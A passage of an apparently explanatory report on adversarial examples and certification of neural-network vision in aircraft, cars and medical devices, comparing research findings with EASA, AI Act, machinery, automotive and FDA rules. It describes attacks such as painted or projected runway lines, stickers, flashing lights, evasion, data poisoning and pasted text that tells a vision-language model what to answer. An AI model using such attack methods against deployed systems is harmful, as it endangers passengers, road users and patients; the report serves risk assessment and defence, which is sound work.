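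Ford and colleagues also applied a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If noise of strength σ causes errors at a rate of at least μ, then at least half of the noisy images lie within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from an error. A flat boundary is the best case. For the model that only just meets a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.77 of an error, however it was trained. Keeping even half of them at least 2 away from any error would require a failure rate below 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ per frame, which no test could demonstrate. Passing a noise test, however long, is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand an attacker.

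Ford and colleagues conclude that attacks and errors in noise are two forms of the same weakness. Their geometric analysis supports this and suggests a simple check on proposed defences, which is to test whether they reduce errors in noise. Several published defences that later proved ineffective had also failed to do so. But a shared cause does not make the two failures equally common. For example, a model with r = 0.77 has many adversarial examples but almost never fails by chance.

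Pixel patterns computed against a particular model are extremely unlikely to arise without an attacker, so Valentin's "minimal likelihood" is correct for them. A certifier who assumes no attacker does not need to consider how the model handles them.

### Rotations and shifts

Many ordinary changes to an image have very few degrees of freedom, so random variation can cover a good part of the possibilities. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) argues that adversarial examples matter even without a malicious attacker. Its experiments rotated test images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. Only three numbers can vary (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift), compared with 150,528 in the colour image above.

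They measured accuracy after one random change, after the worst of ten random changes, and after the worst of all 775 combinations on a grid:

| Test images | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Random pixel noise almost never produces the worst case. In this grid, however, a random draw has a 1 in 775 chance of hitting any given combination, and ten draws are enough to cause much of the loss in accuracy. Cropping does not explain the loss, because accuracy also fell when the team first added a black border to keep the whole image in the frame.

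The ranges tested are wide for a certified product, because a camera bolted to a wing does not roll by 30° relative to the aircraft, and an operational design domain would limit the aircraft's own attitude. The experiment is stronger evidence that such failures are common across those ranges than that they are common on any particular runway.

Defences against pixel changes did not help. A CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training in the L-infinity norm scored 58.3% after one random change and 6.0% in the worst case, much like the undefended network. A manufacturer could therefore meet a certifier's demand for pixel-level robustness without making the system any better at handling everyday changes such as a tilted image.

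In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, at random angles and positions, and showed them to Inception-v3, then a standard image classifier. Inception-v3 labelled the median object correctly in 3.09% of its poses. In some cases, turning an object by eight to ten degrees was enough to change a correct label to a wrong one. ResNet-50, another widely used classifier, also mislabelled 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, and YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different data, mislabelled 75.5% of them.

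The 3% figure covers random poses, including buses that are upside down or very far away. In views common in ordinary photographs, the same network labelled 83% of the renders correctly. But Alcorn and colleagues also found real photographs of unusual poses that the network got wrong. A driving system has to work at accident scenes, where vehicles may be overturned, even though such scenes are rare.

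### Photographs that nobody altered

Some failures occur on images that nobody has altered. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) collected 7,500 unmodified photographs that two ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. Networks that weren't used to select the photographs also did poorly on the collection, called ImageNet-A. DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, compared with an estimated human accuracy of roughly 90%. The networks seemed to rely on background and texture, for example by taking snow as a sign of a shovel. On video of a swimming alligator, the predictions changed from frame to frame between a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

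These pictures are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, since nobody changed them. But they were selected adversarially, so the 2% can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. The selection record is more informative. The team downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies and removed any that either classifier recognised even in part, which left 8,925, or 11%. Some of those were probably mislabelled or unclear, but the share is still many orders of magnitude larger than anything in the noise calculation.

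Networks have become much better at these pictures. *DINOv3* (2025), the report on an image model of that name, states that an earlier network with 22 billion parameters scored 83.8% on ImageNet-A and that two newer models scored higher. An intermediate version of the model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) scored between 86% and 88%, depending on its training, on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in unlikely positions and settings. A certifier should not cite the 2% against a current model. But much of this progress came from very large networks and billions of training images, so a small network in an aircraft may not share it.

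Image compression can also cause failures. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception network, trained on noisy images, on photographs with severe added noise. It labelled 57% correctly when it received the images directly, but only 10% when they had first been saved as JPEG files, although a person can hardly tell the two versions apart. In one case, the network identified a space shuttle with 99% confidence in the direct image but labelled it a submarine in the JPEG version.

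The network's training seems to be part of the cause. Averaged over all strengths of noise, compression lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy from about 68% to 40%, while an ordinary network of the same type fell only from 40% to 37%. Compression, an everyday disturbance, had removed most of the gain from training on noise, an artificial one. Both noise training and adversarial training also made networks less accurate in fog and low contrast. On the most severe contrast setting, the CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training scored 55%, against 85% for the ordinary one.

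### Small shifts in recent models

Models now score better on difficult photographs, but small changes to an image can still change their answers. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered that a picture showed two monarch butterflies, then answered "no" when the picture was shifted two pixels to the left. The probabilities it gave varied widely from one shift to the next, so the answer did not change merely because two options were nearly tied.

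In a test on 560 images, shifting each image horizontally by up to 16 pixels changed GPT-4o's answer at least once for 19% of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%. A single shift changed about 8% of GPT-4o's answers and about 7% of Gemini's. Both models are well behind current ones. The shifts were slightly artificial, because pixels that left one side of the image reappeared on the other.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates in a newer but small model, Qwen3-VL-2B. At least one of a varied set of changes altered the model's answer on 37.6% of images. These changes included pasting in text that told the model what to answer, which is closer to an attack than to an accident. Shifts alone altered the answer on about 17% of images. Larger models in the study were more accurate but no more stable.

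The shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, so average accuracy barely changed. A test report that gives only accuracy before and after a shift would show almost none of this instability, but a control system that receives a new answer in every frame would have to cope with each reversal.

These results would be less worrying if many of the reversals were on questions that the model could not really answer, where the image was already close to the decision boundary. This may be the case, since Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models are much more often correct on images where their answers stay stable, and Qwen3-VL-2B answered only 62% of the unaltered questions correctly. A narrow system that does one task well should have fewer images near the boundary. A certifier can ask for a measurement of how many it has without mentioning attackers.

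### Emergency lights

The best example from a safety-critical setting concerns crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. US regulators investigated a series of these crashes. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) counted 16 of them and asked whether the flashing lights could have contributed. They mounted emergency lights on an ordinary car and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and six other driver-assistance cameras. They ran four publicly available object detectors on the footage.

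The detectors recognised the car in the Tesla footage with a steady confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off, but with the lights on, the confidence of three detectors repeatedly dropped below 0.4, a level at which a system may well fail to detect the car. In one pair of frames, a detector's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.03. The effect was strongest in the dark and depended on the type of light. One detector still recognised the car with at least 0.9 confidence in 90% of frames with blue lights, but its confidence fell below 0.4 in a fifth of frames with red and blue lights.

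The detectors failed in time with the lights. Their confidence rose and fell mainly at about 1.3 cycles a second, the same rate that a light sensor recorded, or one cycle every 18 frames of the dashboard camera that filmed this test. Calculations that assume independent frames therefore do not apply. Feldman and colleagues also added three object trackers, which follow an object from frame to frame and might have filled the gaps, but none of them made up for the lost detections.

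The study does not establish why the Teslas crashed. The team had no access to Tesla's own detector, and investigators had named driver distraction as a primary cause. But the US road safety regulator told the researchers it knew of driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights, so the problem extends beyond the four public detectors.

Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fell outside its bug bounty programme. An attacker could place a flashing light by the road, a threat that Feldman and colleagues also describe, but a police car with its lights on is ordinary traffic. A certification protocol that sorted failures by whether they resemble an attack could omit this one from the safety case, even though it belongs there.

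"Minimal likelihood" is wrong for shifts, compression, unusual views and flashing lights. The studies found failures in several per cent of cases or more under such changes, which can occur without intent or any knowledge of the model. None of the studies measured how often the changes occur per hour of driving or flight, and that rate will differ between a motorway and a runway. If there is no attacker, a manufacturer therefore need not defend against computed pixel patterns, but it should still test for these other changes.

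## What current rules say about assuming an attacker

A manufacturer usually cannot decide by itself that nobody will attack its product. Most rules for aircraft, machines, cars and medical devices require it to look for possible attacks and defend against those that could endanger people. No major set of rules requires defences against adversarial examples in every product. The rules differ most in what they count as an attack. For example, a manufacturer may have to address false markings painted on the ground if they could mislead a factory vehicle, but the security rules for aircraft may not cover them.

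Manufacturers normally collect safety evidence and security evidence in separate files. Different specialists often write them, so each team can wrongly assume that the other has dealt with a particular input.

### Aviation security rules

In Europe, CS 25.1319, reproduced in DMD Solutions' *Cybersecurity Requirements for Airborne Systems*, requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to protect equipment, systems and networks from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that may harm the aeroplane's safety. Manufacturers must show that they have identified and assessed the security risks and reduced them as necessary. They must also provide instructions for maintaining the protection in service.

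The requirement applies even if there is no sign of an attacker. *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes one accepted way to meet it. The manufacturer describes the environment in which the product will operate, lists the assets worth protecting and traces the paths by which someone could attack them. It then assesses how each attack would affect safety and how difficult it would be, given the existing protection. If the combination of severity and difficulty is unacceptable, the manufacturer adds protection and repeats the assessment until the remaining risks are acceptable.

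A manufacturer could still conclude that no realistic attacker can reach its runway camera, but it would have to show this for the particular aircraft and its surroundings. Valentin's i.i.d. argument would not be enough, because it doesn't address what people might try.

EASA expects a manufacturer that relies on protective measures to verify them through analysis, security-focused robustness testing, inspections and reviews. "When necessary", the manufacturer should also test from the perspective of a potential adversary, but EASA does not define when that is. For a neural network, a certifier would have good reason to ask for such a test whenever the assessment shows that an attacker could reach the model's input, since an ordinary test would hardly ever produce a pixel pattern computed to fool the model.

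Whether a risk is acceptable can depend on the type of aircraft. EASA gives the example of an attack with a potential "major" effect, the second-lowest of the four classes of failure, which may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter. For small aeroplanes, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* requires manufacturers who use it to address threats that can cause hazardous or catastrophic failures, including failures that spread through connected systems. This requirement might not cover a camera that only advises the pilot, but it would probably cover one that steers the aeroplane.

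The United States has no equivalent general rule. The FAA proposed one in 2024, but it had not become final by 1 June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026). In the meantime, the FAA writes special conditions for individual projects. That day it published conditions for a Honeywell modification of the Boeing 757-200, because the new network design may allow more outside access, which existing standards do not adequately cover. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, concluded in 2026 that the FAA's current and proposed certification processes align with all the key practices GAO had identified for cybersecurity risks to avionics.

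The FAA usually considers an attacker only when a design introduces new connectivity. A runway camera with no link to an outside network might therefore not prompt a special condition, even though someone could place a deceptive object in its view.

### Paint, projected light and the word "electronic"

The industry documents that EASA accepts define "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" fairly precisely. *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), from the US avionics standards body RTCA, defines it as human action that could affect the aircraft through the unauthorised use, disruption or modification of information or system interfaces, or unauthorised access to them. The definition includes malware and forged data but excludes "physical attacks or electromagnetic disturbance".

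Its European counterpart, EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2014), uses slightly different words. It refers to electronic information and electronic interfaces, and excludes physical attacks and "electromagnetic jamming". EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) has since replaced it. EUROCAE's list of the main changes covers the security process and the analysis of design changes, and doesn't mention a new definition. In separate guidance on information security in aviation organisations, EASA describes the interaction as deliberate, unauthorised electronic activity or communication, such as access to computer systems, networks or data.

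For a runway camera, these definitions lead to roughly the following results:

| What the attacker does | Is it an unauthorised electronic interaction? |
|---|---|
| Alters images between the camera and the network | Yes, because the attacker modifies electronic information |
| Replaces the network's weights during maintenance | Yes, for the same reason |
| Paints a false centreline or a computed pattern on the runway | Almost certainly not, because the attack is physical |
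| Dazzles the camera with a strong light | Probably not, because this resembles jamming |
| Projects a false centreline onto the runway | Unclear, but probably not |

The projected centreline is hard to classify because the documents were evidently not written with cameras and neural networks in mind. One could argue that the camera is an interface of the aircraft and that the projector feeds it false information, much as a forged radio signal deceives a navigation receiver, but the attacker has changed only the scene and has not gained access to any computer, network or data. The two exclusions do not settle the matter either. A sharp false line does not jam the camera, but RTCA's broader word "disturbance" might cover it because light is electromagnetic. Since a manufacturer and an authority could reasonably disagree, they should agree in writing how to treat the case before testing begins.

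RTCA refers readers to Annex 17 of the international civil aviation convention for the safety aspects of physical attacks. The annex covers matters such as access control and the screening of people at airports. This leaves the painted marking to the people who guard the airfield, who would be looking for intruders and obstacles and have no particular reason to know that a faint pattern near the centreline could mislead a neural network.

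EUROCAE's process specification offers a partial remedy by requiring the manufacturer to document its assumptions about external factors, though not to assess the policies and procedures of external systems directly. If the security of a runway camera depends on the airport keeping strangers off the runway and removing unfamiliar markings, the manufacturer should state this in the file. The certifier can then ask whether every approved airport does both.

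### EASA's guidance for machine learning

EASA has also published guidance specifically for machine learning. Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Under its information-security objectives, EASA expects the applicant to do three things for each AI-based system:

- identify the security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning (objective IS-01)
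- document how it will reduce them (IS-02)
- verify that the protective measures work (IS-03)

For the risk assessment, EASA suggests considering "evasion" attacks, its term for attacks with adversarial examples. It also lists attacks on the training data and "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker queries the model and may use the answers to prepare a more harmful attack.

EASA refers applicants to a different chapter of the paper, on learning assurance, for how to verify protection against evasion. That chapter covers the evidence about how the developers trained and tested the model, and its objective LM-13, on the trained model's robustness, includes adversarial cases. The security assessment therefore gives the reason for the test, but the result may be recorded with the model's general robustness evidence, so a certifier who reads only one chapter could miss either the reason or the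 result.

EASA writes in its guidance that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that an AI system's protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore wants systems to fail safely and securely even under unforeseen attacks. This seems more achievable than immunity to every adversarial example, and it lets the manufacturer use the rest of the aircraft as part of the defence.

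A manufacturer must still do the security assessment even if the system has a backup. EASA accepts additional safety measures where the evidence on explainability or learning assurance is incomplete, but does not intend them to make up for gaps in the assessment of safety or information security. A manufacturer could not, for example, leave out the attack analysis because a pilot can take over.

The safety chapter of the same paper relies on averages. An applicant can use a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a model's average error may be in use than in testing. The applicant adds a corresponding margin to the measured performance, converts the result into a failure probability, and accounts for any filtering that follows the model. The bound applies "on average over all inputs", so it depends on having the right distribution of inputs.

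EASA had developed much of this approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds camera systems for aircraft. Their two reports on design assurance for neural networks appeared in 2020 and 2021, and the first used a landing-guidance camera as its main example. The reports' guarantees cover performance over a defined set of operating conditions. These can include glare and haze if the data represent them properly, but the guarantees don't give a probability of failure when someone attacks the system.

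In the safety chapter, EASA says that when a manufacturer duplicates a function to make it more reliable, care is needed in confirming that the supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. Two networks might pass this check on ordinary images and still fail together under a transfer attack. If the security file relies on the second network, the certifier should therefore ask for the same check on attacked images.

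### EASA's pending proposals

None of EASA's guidance on machine learning is binding. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to more AI techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to advanced automation, in which the user may be remote or absent. A runway camera that steers without a pilot's supervision would count as advanced automation.

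The binding rules are to come from a separate process. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). In that 2026 paper, written for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. This work is planned to cover all the related certification specifications and EASA's rules on information security in organisations.

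EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, that the proposal addresses unintended behaviour and data from outside the intended operational domain. The proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be and would prevent safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. For a runway camera, the limit on criticality could matter more than any requirement on adversarial examples, because it might rule out a design in which the network alone keeps the aircraft on the runway.

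For now, a European certifier has to apply CS 25.1319 and can use the concept paper to interpret it for a neural network. The second proposal could change both the definition and the evidence, so it would be unwise to approve a long project on the assumption that either will stay the same.

### Errors and attackers in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product whose AI safety components count as high-risk. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs.

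Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies that may occur within the system or the environment", and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It names adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to make a model err, and requires measures against them "where appropriate".

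Which paragraph applies depends on who or what caused the input. Paragraph 4 applies if dirt on the lens makes a surgical robot's camera misread an image, and paragraph 5 applies if someone puts a transparent sticker with the same pattern on the lens. The model receives the same image either way, and a repair to the model would help in both cases.

The Act partly supports Valentin's policy, because it associates adversarial examples with attackers and does not require defences against them in every system. But paragraph 4 still requires the manufacturer to deal with small, harmful perturbations that arise without an attacker, such as those caused by ordinary camera vibration or compression errors.

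Some deliberate inputs do not fit clearly under either paragraph. For example, a hospital employee might alter a scan to support a false insurance claim. The employee is authorised to use the system, so "unauthorised third party" is an awkward description, even though the employee had no permission to falsify the image. Paragraph 4 might cover the case because it mentions faults arising from interaction with people, but fraud is not usually called a "fault". A careful threat model would include insiders whether or not a court has settled the wording.

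The duty to be "as resilient as possible" also sounds stricter than the duty in paragraph 5 to take measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Neither paragraph specifies a failure rate, a perturbation size or a kind of test. The Act leaves such details to technical standards, and until these are ready, manufacturers have little guidance on how much robustness is enough.

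### The draft standard for adversarial examples

The standard for paragraph 5 is still a draft. *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, 2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, sets out cybersecurity requirements for AI systems. The two bodies circulated it to their members for comment in May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. A separate draft, prEN 18229-2, is to cover accuracy and robustness, so the standards also treat errors and attackers separately.

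CEN and CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, compared with a typical or expected input, that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The definition does not mention intention, so taken literally it would include an image that a scratched lens had altered by chance. A note adds that attacks rely on "carefully crafting or selecting" such inputs. The word "selecting" is useful because an attacker may not need to compute anything. Someone who learns that a runway camera fails when the sun is at a certain low angle could wait for those conditions.

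The rest of the draft concerns attackers, since it defines cybersecurity as resilience against malicious third parties. A manufacturer has to identify vulnerabilities and threats, link them to each other, and decide which risks are relevant. It then selects measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks, and to limit their effects. The draft has separate clauses on the design of adversarial tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria.

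If a technique is not reasonably attainable, manufacturers would be allowed to use an alternative, provided they justify it in the technical documentation. CEN and CENELEC accept that no measure can eliminate every risk. A certifier should therefore expect a reasoned argument about the particular system and not treat a reference to the standard as proof that no adversarial example exists.

### Products and dates under the AI Act

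How Article 15 applies to a product depends on which section of the Act's Annex I covers it. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices. Aircraft, cars and other products in Section B are subject to them only through the rules for each sector.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as safety components in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems that reach the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

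For aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts rules on AI safety components. This is a fairly weak instruction, so the aviation definition of an attack could remain narrower than Article 15's. The wording for machinery is stronger. New requirements must ensure that the relevant parts of the AI Act "are reflected", and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the harmonised standards under the AI Act, so prEN 18282 may also matter to robot makers.

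The amendment also repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Under this rule, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements, so a certifier should check that the declaration covers adversarial examples. The rule will rarely help with the products discussed here, because the Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices, cars and certified aviation products.

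### The "reasonably foreseeable" test

General safety engineering had a test for when to consider attackers long before the AI Act. IEC 61508 is the international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics or software, and many industries base their own standards on it. Its 2010 edition requires engineers to determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including malevolent or unauthorised action. If the hazard analysis finds that such action is a reasonably foreseeable security threat, the engineers should carry out a security threat analysis. If they identify threats, they should analyse the system's vulnerabilities to derive security requirements.

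The EU's new Machinery Regulation makes a similar test part of the law. From 20 January 2027, it replaces a 2006 directive that required control systems to withstand operating stresses and external influences. Under the new regulation, they must also withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Another provision requires safety-relevant software and data to be protected against accidental or intentional corruption.

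This test is wider than the one in aviation because the attempt does not have to be electronic. If someone could foreseeably stick false markings on a warehouse floor to send a driverless truck into a loading bay, the manufacturer has to consider it. The same act on a runway would probably fall outside the aviation definition.

"Reasonably foreseeable" means what a careful manufacturer should expect people to do. International guidance on safety standards explains foreseeable misuse in terms of "readily predictable human behaviour". An attack can therefore be foreseeable even if nobody has tried it on the product. A published method, a cheap tool and an obvious motive might be enough. But an attack is not foreseeable merely because it is possible. Otherwise, manufacturers would have to defend every machine against every conceivable attack.

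The test also differs from a failure rate. Evidence that a certain pattern would appear by chance in fewer than one image in a billion does not show whether an angry former employee would print it. A certifier should reject "adversarial examples are rare" as a reason for leaving out attackers and ask instead about access, motive and skill.

What is foreseeable can change. A method that required a specialist in 2020 may later be available as free software, and an AI agent may carry out the steps for someone with little training. The manufacturer should therefore date the judgement in the file and list the facts behind it, to make clear which developments would require a new assessment. EASA similarly asks aviation applicants to assess new threats that were not foreseen in earlier assessments.

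### Road vehicles

Several standards cover safety and security in cars. ISO 21448, or SOTIF, covers hazards from the limits of a function that is working as designed, including those caused by weather, road conditions and foreseeable misuse by the driver. It excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but its scope does not include attackers as a cause.

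Cybersecurity has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434, under which the manufacturer identifies the vehicle's assets and how someone could compromise them. The manufacturer rates the harm each attack could do and how feasible it is, for instance by the time, expertise and equipment required, and decides how to treat the risk. In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, the manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system, a risk assessment of the vehicle type and sufficient tests of its security measures to obtain approval. The EU has applied the regulation to all new vehicles since July 2024.

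Both documents require the assessment whether or not an attacker exists. It is again unclear where the system's boundary lies. UN Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a stop sign is not a component of the car. But the regulation's annex of threats includes interference with sensors, and a manufacturer can list the camera's output as an asset whose integrity needs protection. A sticker that makes the car misread the sign would then compromise that asset.

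If the manufacturer lists only computers, networks and stored data, it may never consider the sticker. The SOTIF team can exclude it because it is an attack, while the cybersecurity team treats it as a road problem. Tesla's reply to Feldman and colleagues about its bug bounty programme shows that such an input can fall outside a security process, but a bug bounty is not a certification file, and Tesla may handle these inputs elsewhere.

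### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices. A 2022 law added duties for makers of "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Manufacturers must provide reasonable assurance that these devices are secure, list their software components and plan for vulnerabilities that appear after sale. The agency's cybersecurity guidance, updated in June 2025, applies more broadly to devices with software, including those without a network connection.

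The guidance calls for a threat model, a security risk assessment and security tests, including attempts to break into the device. Because past data cannot reliably predict the probability of an attack, manufacturers should assess security risks separately from safety risks, based on how easily someone could exploit a weakness. A device may therefore need better protection even if no one has attacked it in ten years of use.

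In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It lists model evasion, in which someone crafts or modifies inputs to deceive the model, as a threat. It also discusses poisoned training data, stolen models and declining performance over time. The draft treats evasion as a security matter, and treats testing across different patient groups, scanners and hospitals as part of the evidence on performance.

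This arrangement fits the exact-copy X-ray in Vandenburgh's example, where a perfectly robust model may still give a dangerous answer. A test with small pixel changes would not detect the problem. The defence belongs in the hospital's access controls and a check that the scan matches the patient.

In the EU, medical devices remain in Section A of the AI Act's annex, so Article 15 will apply directly to high-risk devices from August 2028. However, by August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing rules for Section A products already give equal or better protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those areas. Manufacturers should not assume that this will exempt them from the requirement on adversarial examples.

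### The regimes compared

| Rules | When must the manufacturer consider an attacker? | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European large aeroplanes (CS 25.1319 and AMC 20-42) | Always, but only for electronic interactions that could affect safety | Security risk assessment, robustness tests, and attacks by testers when necessary | In force |
| US large aeroplanes | When the FAA sets special conditions, usually because of new connectivity | Set for each project | General rule not final in June 2026 |
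| EASA's concept paper, Issue 2 | For each AI-based system | Threat assessment and verified protection, with adversarial cases in robustness tests | Guidance only; comments on proposed Issue 3 closed in August 2026 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | To be settled with the final text and a second proposal | To be settled | Awaiting responses to comments in September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | For high-risk systems, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate | Technical documentation; the draft standard adds adversarial tests | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
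| IEC 61508 | When malevolent action is reasonably foreseeable | Threat analysis, then vulnerability analysis | 2010 edition |
| EU Machinery Regulation | When a malicious attempt is reasonably foreseeable and could create a hazard | Risk assessment and technical documentation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Not under these standards | Tests and analysis of limits, errors and foreseeable misuse | Published in 2022 and 2024 |
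| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | For every vehicle type covered | Threat analysis and security tests | In force, with EU approval depending on the UN regulation |
| US medical devices | For devices with software, with extra legal duties for cyber devices | Threat model, exploitability assessment and security tests | Cybersecurity guidance final; AI guidance issued as a draft in January 2025 |

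The rules usually require the manufacturer to carry out an assessment, and the defences required depend on its result. This is close to Valentin's policy of defending only against an assumed attacker, except that the rules generally do not allow the manufacturer to start by assuming there is no attacker. IEC 61508 and the Machinery Regulation leave the most room to conclude that there is none, but even under these the manufacturer has to explain why an attack is not reasonably foreseeable.

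### Inputs that neither file covers

A pale diagonal line on a runway could make an aircraft's camera misjudge the centreline. The line might come from tyre rubber and worn paint, a contractor's mistake, or a saboteur. The safety file should cover the first two cases. The saboteur's line would fall outside the safety file because it is deliberate, and outside the security file because it is physical.

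A weakness to pale lines may still receive enough attention, because an ordinary test of worn and mistaken runway markings would probably reveal it. A pattern computed to fool the system is more likely to be missed. The safety team can correctly argue that such a pattern will almost never arise by chance, and the security team can correctly say that a printed sheet beside the runway is not an electronic interaction. Both teams' files could then be complete under their own rules without any evidence that the aircraft can handle such a sheet.

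The teams can share a list of inputs that make the model fail, whatever the cause. For each input, they record how it could arise by accident, how a person could produce it and who is responsible for each possibility. Merging the teams' files would not be a good solution, because a failure rate and the difficulty of an attack do not combine into a meaningful number.

For the diagonal line, the safety team would test the positions, colours and degrees of wear that occur at real airports. The security team would consider the most harmful line a person could paint there unnoticed. If the security team excludes the painted line because airport guards should prevent it, the list should name the airport procedure and the person who confirmed that the procedure exists.

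The list is also useful after approval, because EASA wants the manufacturer to consider whether an intentional electronic interaction caused any problem in service. The concept paper separately calls for in-service data that could reveal a change in operating conditions. An unexplained steering error should go to both teams, since the recorded image may not show whether the line came from worn paint or a saboteur.

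## Judging whether an attack on the system is realistic

Where the rules leave room for judgement, an assessor has to decide whether anyone would plausibly attack the system. It helps to ask who would gain from making it fail, what access they would need, whether they could cause the same harm more easily in another way, and how bad that harm would be.

### Motive and access

Much of the research on adversarial examples skips these questions. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than fifty papers on defences. Nearly all assumed that the attacker receives a random ordinary image and may change it by no more than ε. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could see, and found no compelling case.

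Real attackers include people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and crop or re-film the picture to get past automatic copyright checks, and spammers who design images from scratch to get advertisements through a filter. Both groups have an obvious profit motive and no reason to keep their changes small. Viewers of a pirated match, for example, will tolerate an odd border.

Hardly anyone would make money by causing a car to miss a stop sign, but a dismissed employee, an extortionist or a hostile state might still have a reason to do it. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to give at least one motivating example for any kind of attack they study. Assessors could do the same by describing a specific kind of attacker, what that attacker wants and where they would stand.

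The attacker may be the vehicle's owner. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), a guide to rating attacks on car electronics, points out that assessors easily overlook owners because the security standard focuses on harm to road users. An owner who defeats a speed limiter or disables a safety monitor endangers other people and has unlimited time alone with the vehicle. A lorry driver who wants to fool a drowsiness camera is in the same position.

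An attacker's access includes the chance to practise. A stranger can reach a road sign in minutes and can rent a popular car to test an attack in an empty car park. Practising against an airliner's runway camera would be much harder, even for someone who could get past the airport fence.

### Easier ways to cause the same harm

The standard illustration of a dangerous adversarial example is a stop sign with a subtle pattern on it. Gilmer and colleagues object, much as Serban and colleagues did, that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

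An attacker may not have to alter an input, because every model gets some ordinary inputs wrong and the attacker can look for those. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defence which lowers ordinary accuracy makes such inputs easier to find.

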